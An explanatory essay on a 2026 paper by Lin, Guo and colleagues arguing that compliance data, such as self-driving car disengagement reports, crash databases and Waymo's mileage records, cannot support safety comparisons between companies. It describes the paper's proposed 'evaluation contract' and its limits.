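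Even complete and honest data may not let an overseer answer their question. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) argues that people often compare systems using records that were collected for monitoring or legal compliance and cannot support such comparisons. Its main example is self-driving cars. California required companies testing these cars to report "disengagements", but each company chose its own vehicles, routes and testing strategy. A company that tested on empty roads might report fewer disengagements than a competitor with a better car.

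Federal crash data alone cannot show an outside observer which company's cars are safer, because the data do not adjust for distance driven and can include several reports of the same crash. Suppose company A reports 10 crashes after driving 1 million miles, and company B reports 20 after driving 10 million. A had 10 crashes per million miles and B had two. Even these rates would not show whose cars were safer if A drove through crowded cities and B on dry motorways.

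Lin and colleagues propose an "evaluation contract" that begins with the claim someone wants to make. Before using the data, the evaluator specifies what the claim means, which conditions it covers, how many opportunities for failure there were, how the events were recorded and who controlled the records. The evaluator should do this before the system goes into use, because nobody can later recover information that the company did not log.

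The argument also applies to platform data, such as the very unequal numbers of statements of reasons that TikTok and X filed. Little of this is new to specialists in measurement. Lin and colleagues support their position with one case study and do not test their contract, and they accept that its usefulness outside driving needs more research. Their criticism applies only to comparative claims, so a compliance record can still reveal a failure or disprove a company's statement that something never happens.

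The company that runs a system usually has the best information about it, but also the strongest interest in the result. An analysis of Waymo's driverless cars compared their crashes over 7.14 million miles with estimates for human drivers. It used the company's mileage records, which the public crash databases don't include. Because the analysis relied on company records, its result is harder for outsiders to check. The mileage is also too low to establish differences in the rarest and most severe crashes, which would take hundreds of millions of miles.

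Lin and colleagues would not exclude companies from evaluations, since they often hold necessary data that nobody else has. They recommend openness about methods, controlled access for outsiders and independent replication. Openness about methods is the weakest of these on its own, because a second team that receives the same incomplete records will repeat the same mistake. An outside team could compare Waymo's crash counts with police and insurance records, but to check the mileage it would need the company's raw logs and some way to test them against the cars.
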